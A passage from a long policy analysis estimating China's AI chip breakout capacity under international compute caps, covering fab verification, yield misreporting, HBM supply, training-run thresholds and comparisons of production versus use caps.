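A new source of memory would therefore matter more. In July 2026, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) reported that Huawei, SwaySure and the government were planning a large DRAM plant in Shenzhen. it-daily's *China's Memory Manufacturing Push* puts the plant's planned capacity at 140,000 wafers a month, or 40% of the capacity CXMT was due to reach by the end of 2026. But Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?* says that nobody has independently confirmed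 the plan and that many of the technical details come from a single account on X. The plant would add nothing to the reserve until it had machines.

### Unclear owners, false declarations and secret fabs

Discussions of "hidden" Chinese capacity often combine three separate problems: fabs whose owner is unclear, known fabs that misreport what they make, and fabs that nobody outside China knows about.

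It is unclear who owns the Huawei-linked plants, but their locations are public. Whether Huawei or Shenzhen owns PXW does not affect the size of China's reserve, because the government could direct PXW's output in either case. An analyst who looks only at SMIC would leave these plants out, while one who adds a forecast for Huawei's fabs to a national total might count them twice. If the plants came to match SMIC, as claimed, an estimate that left them out would miss half of China's AI logic capacity.

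False declarations are harder to deal with. Suppose a production cap allowed SMIC to start 5,000 Ascend wafers a month and required it to report every working die. Nobody outside SMIC knows its true yield. If 40% of the dies worked and SMIC reported 35%, it could set aside the difference:

- 5,000 wafers × 143 dies × 5% = about 36,000 dies a month
- 36,000 dies ÷ 2 per accelerator × 80% packaging yield = about 14,000 accelerators
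- 14,000 × 0.5 × 12 months = about 86,000 H100-equivalents a year

That is roughly 8% of China's estimated output in 2026, with no secret building or extra wafers. The dies would also be ready when the cap collapsed, whereas a fab needs months to make new ones. Under a use cap, SMIC could make the same dies openly, and China would have a reason to lie only if it wanted to keep some finished chips out of the monitored data centres.

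A declaration could also be false about research lines. Tsai and Li report ten research sites linked to Huawei in Shenzhen, Dongguan and Qingdao, so large that many analysts suspect they also do limited production. One phase of a Dongguan complex is expected to cost $4.3 billion. A research line that started 500 Ascend wafers a month at ordinary yields would supply about 60,000 H100-equivalents a year, though experimental wafers usually yield far fewer good dies.

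No public evidence points to a Chinese AI chip fab that is entirely unknown abroad, but this is weak reassurance, because a well-hidden fab would leave no such evidence. The supposedly secret Huawei-linked network suggests that fab buildings are hard to hide. Construction in Guanlan began in 2022, the trade press was discussing Huawei's plants by 2023, and newspapers had satellite pictures by 2025. Outsiders still don't know what happens inside the plants.

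### How visible a fab is

A fab that could noticeably enlarge China's reserve would be a major industrial site. If, as a rough assumption, a 7nm-class wafer takes 1,000 to 2,000 kilowatt-hours to make, a fab starting 20,000 wafers a month draws 27 to 55 megawatts continuously. It also needs thousands of cubic metres of water a day, plants to purify that water and treat the waste, and a steady supply of nitrogen and hazardous gases.

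Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well monitors could find hidden data centres from such signs. In a test they cite, a classifier working from satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones in its sample. It identified the large ones by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten offer no similar estimate for fabs, but a large fab draws several times as much power as the smallest data centre the classifier found reliably.

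Finding a fab is easier than determining what it makes. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a data centre's constant demand for power looks much like that of a smelter, a paper mill or a chip fab. Similarly, a fab making Huawei's Ascend chips could look from above like one making chips for cars. China has many ordinary fabs, so monitors would more often have to work out what a known plant makes than search for an unknown one.

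Fabs are easier to trace through their tools. By the exposure counts used earlier, a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month needs about 23 immersion lithography machines. Each comes from a manufacturer that keeps sales records and often services the machine on site. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chipmaking equipment alongside chips for this reason. Tracing would become harder as Chinese toolmakers replaced foreign ones, because their sales records are in China.

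Staff and suppliers also leave traces. A large fab employs thousands of people, many with rare skills, and some of them change jobs or talk to journalists. It also needs regular deliveries of light-sensitive resist, nearly all of it imported. Foreign governments can get customs records and suppliers' accounts, but they would need China's cooperation to get Chinese electricity and water data.

Inspectors inside a known fab could count blank wafers on delivery and compare the number with finished and scrapped ones. They could also tell whether a wafer carries Ascend 950 dies or phone processors, because the Ascend dies are about three times the size. A wafer holds about 143 of them, compared with more than 450 of the phone processors in Epoch AI's example. To catch a false yield figure, inspectors would have to test a sample of rejected dies themselves and watch the fab destroy the rest.

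SMIC would object that such access exposes its process secrets to rivals. The objection has some force, since detailed yield data would show foreign governments where its weaknesses are. Inspectors could start by counting wafers and measuring dies, which reveals much less than examining machine settings. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would track chip production but only three would inspect fabs. Tracking that relied on a fab's own figures would repeat any false ones.

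### Secret fabs and the level of the cap

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret fab could not make frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex to build unnoticed. They expect this to hold for some years. If the computing power needed for dangerous AI fell far enough, smaller and simpler fabs would suffice and secret ones would become feasible. Even then, they think monitors would find a hidden fab more easily than a hidden data centre.

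The argument about complexity fits China poorly because it depends on the concentrated foreign supply chain for the most advanced chips. China already has working 7nm-class processes, hundreds of immersion lithography machines and engineers who know how to use them, and SMIC is licensing its processes to Hua Hong, so a second Chinese fab would not have to start from nothing. The argument about size holds up better, since China can't reduce the power or the number of tools that a plant making tens of thousands of wafers a month needs.

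The number of wafers needed for a violation depends on the cap. Four of the eight proposals set a ceiling for training runs, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table gives the number of Ascend 950s needed to reach each ceiling in three months, assuming that the chips run at 30% of their rated speed and that each logic wafer yields 20 working accelerators. The last column compares the number of wafers needed with a month's national output of 20,000 wafers.

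| Ceiling (FLOP) | Ascend 950s | Logic wafers | Share of a month's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 420 | 21 | 0.1% |
| 10²⁵ | 4,200 | 210 | 1% |
| 10²⁷ | 420,000 | 21,000 | 106% |

Under the loosest ceiling, Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion holds for China. Hidden production would have to exceed a month of the country's entire 7nm-class output, which would require a large plant or years of diversion. Under the strictest ceiling, 21 wafers would be enough, fewer than one standard carrier holds. China could take them from a known fab or a research line, so it would have no reason to build a secret fab. For a country in China's position, the threshold is already low enough for undeclared chips to matter, and inspecting known fabs would be more useful than searching for unknown ones.

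Those 21 wafers would matter for secret cheating but hardly at all for an open breakout, in which China could use the hundreds of thousands of accelerators it had already declared. Undeclared production would add significantly to the breakout reserve only if it accumulated. At the rate in the yield example, China would have undeclared dies equivalent to about 430,000 H100s after five years under a cap, nearly half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. To use them as finished Ascends, China would also have to hide the memory or the packaged chips.

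## How fast output could grow if a cap collapsed

How fast China's output could grow depends on when the cap collapses. This forecast considers a collapse on the last day of 2026 and one on the last day of 2028, and assumes that China's chip lines keep running until the collapse. The 2026 case is an estimate of what the present industry could do. The totals count only accelerators that China finishes after the collapse, because the stock it already holds would depend on the kind of cap.

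### From weeks to years

In the first weeks, China could add computing power only by releasing finished accelerators. From about the first month to the fourth, it could make new ones from existing parts. Huawei may still hold older Ascend dies that could provide up to 590,000 H100-equivalents if finished as 910Cs, but little foreign memory is left to pair with them. Most of the supply in these months would therefore come from dies and memory stacks that were already in production.

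Wafers that China started after the collapse would begin to add to accelerator output five to eight months later. Epoch AI allows five months and JP Morgan eight, largely because they count from different wafers. Epoch AI counts from when a memory wafer enters the fab, because its forecast treats memory as the bottleneck and logic dies as available. JP Morgan, as 3DTested reports, counts from a blank logic wafer at SMIC. The five-month figure applies if China has spare logic dies and is waiting for memory, and the eight-month figure applies if SMIC has to move lines from phone chips to Ascends.

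New production lines would take one to three years, or longer. Huawei's Guanlan line is a slow example, at four years or more from the start of construction to full operation. A new line that copied a working SMIC process with proven tools should be quicker.

These delays greatly affect any forecast. Epoch AI's two timing adjustments, the five-month lag and the use of year-end capacity figures, cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three-quarters.

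### The inputs

The table lists what goes into the calculation. Most figures come from the estimates already discussed, and the rest are assumptions.

| Input | Collapse at the end of 2026 | Collapse at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers a month at the collapse | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| One year later | 55,000 | 200,000 |
| Two years later | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Usable memory per HBM wafer | 307 GB | 613 GB |
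| Accelerator with HBM | 950DT, 96 GB | 960DT, 288 GB |
| Accelerators with slower memory, a year | 750,000 950PRs | 750,000 960PRs |
| 7nm-class logic wafers a month | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| H100-equivalents per logic wafer | 10.1 | 10.1 |

The HBM wafer figures up to 2028 are SemiAnalysis forecasts, which Epoch AI also uses. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could reasonably have ten times as much HBM capacity in 2030 as at the end of 2026, which gives the 2030 figure of 300,000. XMC adds a tenth to CXMT's output throughout. The calculation uses all of this memory because in a breakout it would hardly matter whether Huawei or a rival got it. Huawei's rivals are not negligible. Cambricon, for example, aimed to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

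The figure of 307 gigabytes per wafer assumes today's poor yields. The calculation doubles it for 2028 because Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under a million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM that year. With 288 gigabytes in each chip, that requires each wafer to yield about twice as much usable memory as it does now.

The estimate assumes 30,000 logic wafers for 2026, between the figures from Nikkei's sources (under 20,000) and SemiAnalysis (60,000), and assumes that output doubles for 2028. It holds both levels flat after a collapse because losing foreign servicing could cancel out the gains from new tools. Each wafer yields 25 pairs of good dies, and 20 of those pairs become working accelerators, each equivalent to 0.505 H100s.

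Memory becomes computing power as follows, for a collapse at the end of 2026:

- 307 GB × 1.1 (to include XMC) × 80% packaging yield = 270 GB per wafer in working accelerators
- 270 GB ÷ 96 GB = 2.8 accelerators
- 2.8 × 0.505 = 1.42 H100-equivalents per HBM wafer

Accelerators finished in 2027 would contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2026 and July 2027. If CXMT's capacity rises in a straight line between the yearly figures, it would start 385,000 wafers in that period. At 1.42 H100-equivalents per wafer, that is enough memory for about 550,000 H100-equivalents.

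### Three cases

The *HBM-only case* includes only accelerators with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The *mixed-memory case* adds accelerators like the 950PR at the rate Huawei planned for 2026. In the *all-logic case*, SMIC and the other Chinese fabs switch every 7nm-class wafer to AI chips on the day of the collapse, and chips use slower memory when there isn't enough HBM. Output is the same as in the mixed-memory case for the first eight months, until the switched wafers are finished.

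The table gives cumulative H100-equivalents.

| Collapse | Case | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | HBM only | 220,000 | 550,000 | 1.6 million |
| End of 2026 | Mixed memory | 410,000 | 930,000 | 2.3 million |
| End of 2026 | All logic | 410,000 | 1.8 million | 5.4 million |
| End of 2028 | HBM only | 1.1 million | 2.6 million | 7.3 million |
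| End of 2028 | Mixed memory | 1.4 million | 3.3 million | 8.8 million |
| End of 2028 | All logic | 1.4 million | 4.4 million | 12 million |

Production would accelerate only in the all-logic case. In the other two, the lines would make what they would have made anyway, but China could use the output as it liked. If the cap collapsed at the end of 2026, first-year output in the mixed-memory case would be slightly below the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that China probably made in 2026, because Chinese HBM would mostly replace the exhausted foreign stock.

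SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, or about 4 million H100-equivalents, if it had HBM for every advanced logic die. The all-logic case gives a similar figure, 3.6 million H100-equivalents a year once the switched wafers start to arrive, but it assumes half as many wafers, smaller dies and different yields.

The early HBM figures are the least certain. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume in late November, although Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. If the wafers CXMT started between August and December 2026 prove worthless, the HBM-only total after six months drops from 220,000 to about 44,000. The 24-month total falls only from 1.6 million to 1.4 million.

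### Which input is scarcest

If the cap collapsed at the end of 2026, memory would limit output throughout in the HBM-only case. By the end of the second year, the accelerators in that case and the 950PRs would together take about 14,500 logic wafers a month. That is below the 18,000 a month that, according to Zafar, Morgan Stanley considered the most SMIC could devote to AI chips by 2027.

Liang and Li describe SMIC's shortage of 7nm-class capacity as a more immediate problem for Chinese AI than chip design. In a breakout, the government could eliminate part of that shortage by switching production lines from phone processors to AI chips.

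In the all-logic case, packaging probably becomes the limit. Thirty thousand wafers a month would supply dies for 750,000 packages a month, and Huawei's entire 2026 output required only about 156,000. The slower memory would be easier to get. It would take 65,000 to 87,000 ordinary DRAM wafers a month, around a fifth of CXMT's capacity, though memory is already short worldwide.

China could also expand packaging faster than most other steps. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and Epoch AI notes that most die-bonding machines fall outside the export controls. At Besi, the leading Dutch maker of one type of bonding machine, China's share of sales rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Those machines stack dies vertically, which the Ascend 950 doesn't need, so the increase is better evidence that China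 can buy packaging tools than of how many 950s it could package.

The next table changes one input at a time for the collapse at the end of 2026. It gives millions of H100-equivalents after 24 months.

| Change | HBM only | Mixed memory | All logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Memory yield doubles at once | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| HBM capacity stays at 30,000 wafers a month | 1.0 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
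| Logic yield is 20% instead of 35% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Packaging yield is 60% instead of 80% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Packaging capacity only triples from its 2026 level | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

Uncertainty about the number of logic wafers matters even more. The all-logic case gives 3.8 million at 20,000 wafers a month and about 10 million at SemiAnalysis' figure of 60,000.

By the end of 2028, memory is less of a constraint. The mixed-memory case would use about 55,000 of the 60,000 logic wafers by its 24th month, so switching the remaining lines adds only about a third to the total. Epoch AI similarly notes that Huawei could stretch its memory by pairing more logic with each gigabyte, but that SMIC's wafer output might then become the bottleneck. More HBM from abroad would run into the same limit. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make about 11 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it smuggled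 in ten times its domestic HBM supply, a flow worth over $40 billion that Epoch AI considers implausible. At 10.1 H100-equivalents per wafer, those chips would need about 90,000 logic wafers a month.

### Running lines and idle lines

The forecast is based on full, well-practised production lines, which China has now. Demand for chips that support AI kept SMIC and Hua Hong busy in the second quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026).

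A line that had stood idle for years would be worth much less. The engineers who know much of how to correct a drifting process would have left for other jobs. Machines need recalibration after a long stop, and multi-patterning leaves little room for error. An idle line also would not improve. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC's yields to rise as its 7nm-class processes mature, but processes mature only when the line is making wafers.

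Suppose that restarting an idle fab takes six months and that its yield on Ascend dies has fallen to 20%. Both figures are guesses. The table compares such a fab with production lines that kept running, for the all-logic case and a cap that collapses at the end of 2026.

| What the 7nm-class lines did before the collapse | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Made AI chips and phone chips | 1.8 million | 5.4 million |
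| Made phone chips only | 1.2 million | 4.8 million |
| Stood idle | 0 | 1.7 million |

If China's fabs make phone chips while the cap is in force, they keep their staff, tuned machines and low defect rate. China then preserves nearly all of its two-year capacity and loses only the accelerators it would otherwise have made in the first eight months after a collapse. If the fabs sit idle instead, it loses about two thirds of the 24-month total, including everything in the first year.

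CXMT could keep its ordinary DRAM lines running under the cap, but it would get no practice in stacking memory for HBM, where it still has the most to learn. If HBM production stopped now, China's HBM yields would still be 20% to 30% when the cap ended. This would have a fairly small effect on the all-logic case, because most of the chips in that case use slower memory.

### Buildings and electricity

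At 1.5 kilowatts for each Ascend 950, including networking and cooling, the chips in the mixed-memory case need 1.2 gigawatts after six months and about 7 gigawatts after 24 months, compared with 16 gigawatts after 24 months in the all-logic case.

China could generate the power more easily than it could build the data centres. A constant load of sixteen gigawatts would use about 140 terawatt-hours a year, less than 2% of the more than 10,000 that China generates. The fastest current plan for a one-gigawatt site allows twelve months, and China would have to finish sixteen such sites, with transformers, cooling and grid connections, within two years of the collapse. Existing Ascend sites are small by comparison. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest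 work*.

China could make room by removing other servers, or by building data center shells while the cap still held. If it did neither, many of the chips in the all-logic case would sit in warehouses for months, and that case's 24-month total would overstate the computing power in use.

### Measured against Nvidia

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's annual output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. Output of about 50 million in 2027 would fit that forecast and roughly match the recent growth in the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts at about 2.5 times a year.

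On those figures, if the cap collapsed at the end of 2026, China would add about 2% as much as Nvidia's suppliers in the first year in the mixed-memory case and less than 4% in the all-logic case. The shares after two years are nearly the same. At its 2026 rate, Nvidia would produce as much in 15 days as China would in a full year in the mixed-memory case. If the cap collapsed at the end of 2028 and Nvidia's output had levelled off at 100 million a year, China's share after two years would be 4% to 6%.

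Broadcom, an American supplier like Nvidia, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei makes in a year.

The gap would be smaller if foreign production stalled, but even if Nvidia merely continued at its 2026 rate for two years, the all-logic case would reach only 12% of its output. The United States wouldn't need to draw on stockpiles or speed up its suppliers to keep that lead, and it would have little ability to do either quickly. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Finds No Broad Peak Signal Across Semiconductor Cycle* (2026) reports the bank's estimate that cloud companies hold only two to three weeks' supply of AI chips, and that meaningful additions to capacity won't arrive before early 2028.

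If the cap had also closed TSMC's AI chip lines, both sides would have to restart production from blank wafers. TSMC processes wafers faster than SMIC, so American supply would probably recover first if TSMC's fabs had kept making other products.

### Measured against a training run

A state that wants one very capable model doesn't need to match Nvidia. It needs enough connected chips for the training run. The calculation for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days is short:

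- An Ascend 950 performs 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second.
- At 30% utilisation, it completes 3 × 10¹⁴ useful ones.
- Ninety days are 7.8 million seconds, so each chip contributes 2.3 × 10²¹.
- 10²⁶ ÷ 2.3 × 10²¹ = about 43,000 chips.

The number of chips needed for a training run depends on precision and utilisation. Many developers train partly at sixteen-bit precision, where the 950 should be about half as fast. The table gives the number of chips needed for the same run.

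| Chip and precision | 20% utilisation | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950, eight-bit | 64,000 | 43,000 | 32,000 |
| Ascend 950, sixteen-bit | 129,000 | 86,000 | 64,000 |
| Ascend 910C, sixteen-bit | 82,000 | 55,000 | 41,000 |

Even the largest of these numbers is about a month of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate, and 43,000 chips is ten days' worth.

A run of that size is near the frontier. In December 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the statement came from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responded to a proposal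 by OpenAI's chief scientist that developers set common limits using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that some of the models had used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ FLOP. A training run of that size needs a tenth as many chips as one of 10²⁶ FLOP.

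### Is a small reserve enough?

The disclosure strengthens the view that China could do a great deal with a few per cent of the world's chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called it very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power, because they assume that only large, monitored clusters can train dangerous models. If algorithms keep improving, any given capability will require fewer and fewer chips. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs barely grow.

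Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, thought the alarm was overstated. Anthropic's disclosure described most of its models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that newer methods could reproduce it with 10²⁶, and that the largest model planned for 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. He is an outsider, but his estimates are consistent with the disclosure's wording.

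A Chinese developer might also need more compute than Anthropic did. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other companies, and its best methods are secret. The training run is only part of the compute required, since researchers use many chips for experiments before they settle on a design.

Gains after pretraining favour China less than the 10²⁶ figure suggests. Kaplan's data show that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Reinforcement learning can produce such gains, but it depends more on HBM than pretraining does, and HBM is the part China finds hardest to make.

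How much the reserve matters depends on how large a training run has to be to be considered dangerous. The next table shows how long China would take to make enough chips for runs of different sizes if the cap collapsed at the end of 2026. It assumes 90-day runs on Ascend 950s at eight-bit precision and 30% utilisation, counts only chips finished after the collapse, and excludes the 90 days of training.

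| Training run | H100-equivalents needed | HBM only | Mixed memory | All logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 22,000 | 3 weeks | 11 days | 11 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 220,000 | 6 months | 3½ months | 3½ months |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.2 million | over 2 years | 23 months | 13 months |

New production hardly matters for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Chinese companies have already made accelerators equivalent to about 2 million H100s, roughly ninety times what the run requires, and a few large clusters would be enough. If the ability to train at that scale is the danger, China would have it on the first day of a breakout, even if SMIC's production lines had closed the day before.

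New production matters most for much larger runs. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need either a third of a year's output or an unusually large share of existing chips connected in one network. At 10²⁸ FLOP, switching all logic chip production to AI chips would save China ten months. The table's figures for a run this size are optimistic, because no one has trained a model on 4 million Ascends and the data centres would probably not be ready.

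The reserve is therefore too small for a long contest over total computing power, in which China would fall further behind every month. But it is not too small if a single model at or slightly below the 2026 frontier could do serious harm. China's ability to train that model depends on the chips it holds and the algorithms it knows, and very little on how fast its factories can expand.

Running models may turn out to be a more important use of chips than training them. A country that wanted thousands of AI agents to do research or attack computer networks would need chips for as long as the agents worked, and more chips would mean more agents. Monthly chip production would therefore still matter after a training run had succeeded.

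### How much warning others would get

The all-logic case gives other governments the longest warning. The first additional accelerators would arrive eight months after the switch, and a 90-day training run on those chips would bring the total to 11 months, close to the one-year breakout time that American negotiators wanted from the Iran deal. During those months, phone makers would run short of processors, ordinary memory would become scarcer, and satellites could watch gigawatt-scale data centres being built.

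China could shorten the warning time by starting early. A use cap would not forbid SMIC from switching its production lines to Ascend chips while the agreement held, so the eight months could pass before China announced anything. Other states would get their warning only if they had agreed beforehand to treat such a switch as a sign of breakout.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations on existing chips could come with very little warning. The 43,000 Ascend 950s needed to finish it in three months would draw about 64 megawatts, enough for satellites to find the building, but the images wouldn't show what the chips were computing. If China expelled inspectors, that would be an immediate warning, and the run would then take three months, or 24 days on the 160,000 chips in DeepSeek's planned cluster. The United States could lift its own limits at once, but that would not stop the run.

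## Limiting chip production or limiting chip use

If China left an agreement and began a training run the same day, the United States couldn't stop the run, but the agreement could have limited how many chips China had for it. A cap on use lets finished chips accumulate in monitored data centres, where China's government could seize them if it left. Capping production instead would keep that stock small, but China may still have the fabs, tools and engineers to make more chips.

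### The reserve after five years

Suppose a cap begins at the end of 2026 and collapses five years later. China starts with about 2 million H100-equivalents of domestically made accelerators, a tenth of its working chips fail each year, and its chip industry stays at its 2026 size. The failure rate and the constant industry size are invented for this example.

Under a use cap, Chinese companies keep making about 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year, or 5.5 million over five years. About 4.5 million of those still work at the end, along with 1.2 million of the original 2 million, so China has 5.7 million on the day of the collapse.

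Under a production cap, China has only the 1.2 million. How fast it could add to them after the collapse depends on whether its production lines kept running or sat idle under the cap. The table assumes that every 7nm-class line switches to AI chips after the collapse, and it uses the output calculated earlier for running and idle lines. The totals are in millions of H100-equivalents and do not subtract chips that fail after the collapse.

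| During the cap | On the day of collapse | 12 months later | 24 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use cap: lines made AI chips and phone chips | 5.7 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| Production cap: lines made phone chips only | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Production cap: lines stood idle | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Production cap: inspectors removed the tools | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A production cap that lets the production lines make phone chips removes most of the stock of AI chips but little of the capacity to make more. The size of the stock matters most for very large training runs. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days needs about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, which China would have immediately under a use cap. Under a production cap, it would start with about 1.2 million. Making the other million would take about 11 months if the lines had been making phone chips, and about 20 months if they had been idle. For a run of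 10²⁶ FLOP, the type of cap makes no difference, because 1.2 million H100-equivalents is more than fifty times what the run needs.

Assuming that China's chip industry stays at its 2026 size makes the use cap look safer than it would be. If output grew as in the mixed-memory forecast and levelled off in 2031, China would make about 17 million H100-equivalents over the five years. The American stock would grow much faster, since at its 2026 rate Nvidia alone would ship 115 million in that time.

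### What the proposals would do to chip factories

Most proposals mainly limit chip use. The central provision of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, for example, is a ban on developing AI systems with more than a set amount of computing power.

The draft by Scher and colleagues also starts by capping chip use. Factories may keep making AI chips as long as inspectors can track each new chip from fabrication to a declared data centre. Monitoring covers logic dies, HBM, packaging, testing and assembly. A plant that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips until they can.

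The draft's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, may later limit the number of AI chips made each year. The limit would allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth, but not for a stockpile that would speed up a breakout.

The agreement's rules are stricter for chipmaking equipment than for chips. Member states may normally sell each other AI chips, but any transfer of chipmaking equipment needs the council's unanimous consent. The council would consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues reason that AI chips last only a few years, while a factory can supply new ones for much longer. They worry most about a country that joins, builds up a supply chain and then withdraws.

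Because this clause covers transfers within a country as well as between countries, Washington could veto the sale of a Chinese lithography machine to SMIC, and Beijing could veto an ASML delivery to Intel. Another clause lets members freely trade equipment for making advanced chips that aren't AI chips, but the same immersion machine can print both phone processors and Ascend dies. The first clause could therefore cover nearly every advanced tool or hardly any, depending on how the negotiators defined the equipment.

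Scher and colleagues would ban all new AI chips only if states could not monitor production or prevent smuggling, because chips that run permitted models are useful. They acknowledge that allowing new chips shortens breakout time. A country that kept its chips and supply chain might move too fast for others to stop it, whereas rebuilding both after losing them might take a decade or more.

Plan A is more permissive. It comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains its chip controls in an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan. The United States and China would take joint control of new chips from TSMC, Intel and SMIC. They would tell the factories to supply only licensed customers and send auditors to check. All chips,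 new and old, would go to data centres that both countries audit.

Plan A would slow the growth of computing power but not stop it. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes how governments would auction permits for scarce new capacity. The AI Futures Project wants most AI progress to come from additional chips rather than better algorithms, because chips are easier to monitor. The breakout reserve would therefore grow as an intended part of the plan.

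Production limits are more prominent in the second of the two proposals that include them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would combine production quotas and export controls with a chip registry and hardware that blocks training runs above a limit. They want to prevent dangerous training by acting early in the supply chain, and they think the regime would probably fail if it lacked legal limits, tracing or hardware controls. They also expect better algorithms to make any fixed compute threshold obsolete. A quota would also become obsolete, because a stock of chips that is harmless when negotiators agree on it may be dangerous five years later.

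### How many chips could stay hidden

Plan A depends on finding the chips that already exist. It estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of them, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and governments could trace others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

Public research has located far fewer. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to an owner, but identified the buildings that house only 15%. Governments should do much better, because Epoch AI was looking only for very large sites and governments can also demand records and use spies. But the 98.5% figure assumes a search that no government has attempted.

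Smuggling makes China a difficult case. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock, twice the share that Plan A predicts will stay hidden. Many smuggled chips probably run in large commercial data centres, so they aren't necessarily hidden, but sales records would lead inspectors to the wrong owners.

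Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. If 1.5% of them stayed hidden, those 28,000 or so could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks. Plan A still calculates that a hidden project of this relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The hidden chips would therefore break a strict cap but would not be enough to win a race, because a decisive advantage would take far more than one training run at the 2026 frontier.

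### The proposal to dismantle the supply chain

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A would not dismantle the chip supply chain instead. They could destroy a large share of existing GPUs, along with the fabs, the best EUV machines and the equipment for making those machines, and disperse the engineers. The reader thought rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would then take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to revive a failed agreement.

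Someone who appears to be one of the plan's authors replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but warned that 100,000 hidden GPUs would give their owner a much greater advantage in a world with few others. The reader answered that spies would probably discover such a project, and that GPUs mostly fail after about five years of use. A hidden project could not replace them if no factory made any.

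Another participant objected that countries would benefit less from such a pause because they would not have advanced AI to help with safety research. A different participant suggested keeping the supply chain but heavily restricting the supply of computing power, and guessed that this might gain 15 to 30 years.

Destroying EUV machines would close TSMC's most advanced lines but leave SMIC's 7nm-class lines running, because SMIC has no EUV machines. To shrink China's reserve, inspectors would have to remove immersion DUV machines, which China also uses to make memory and the 28nm chips in cars and appliances. Removing them would therefore harm much more than China's AI industry.

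### Counting chips and watching their use

Supporters of production caps argue that production is easier to check than use. They assume that few factories can make AI chips, and that inspectors can count wafers more easily than they can tell what a running chip is computing.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that stopping AI chip production would be simple and that monitoring a few key suppliers would be enough to prevent secret supply chains. The argument relies mainly on TSMC and ASML. Inspectors in China would have to cover SMIC, Hua Hong, the Huawei-linked plants, CXMT and XMC, which is still a short list.

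The second assumption is also sound for now. Alexander expects the technology for monitoring data centres to take one or two years to develop. Until then, Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips and switching off any whose use they can't verify. Rougher checks could come sooner. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can verify, now or soon, how much computing power there is, where it is and how it is divided between training and running models.

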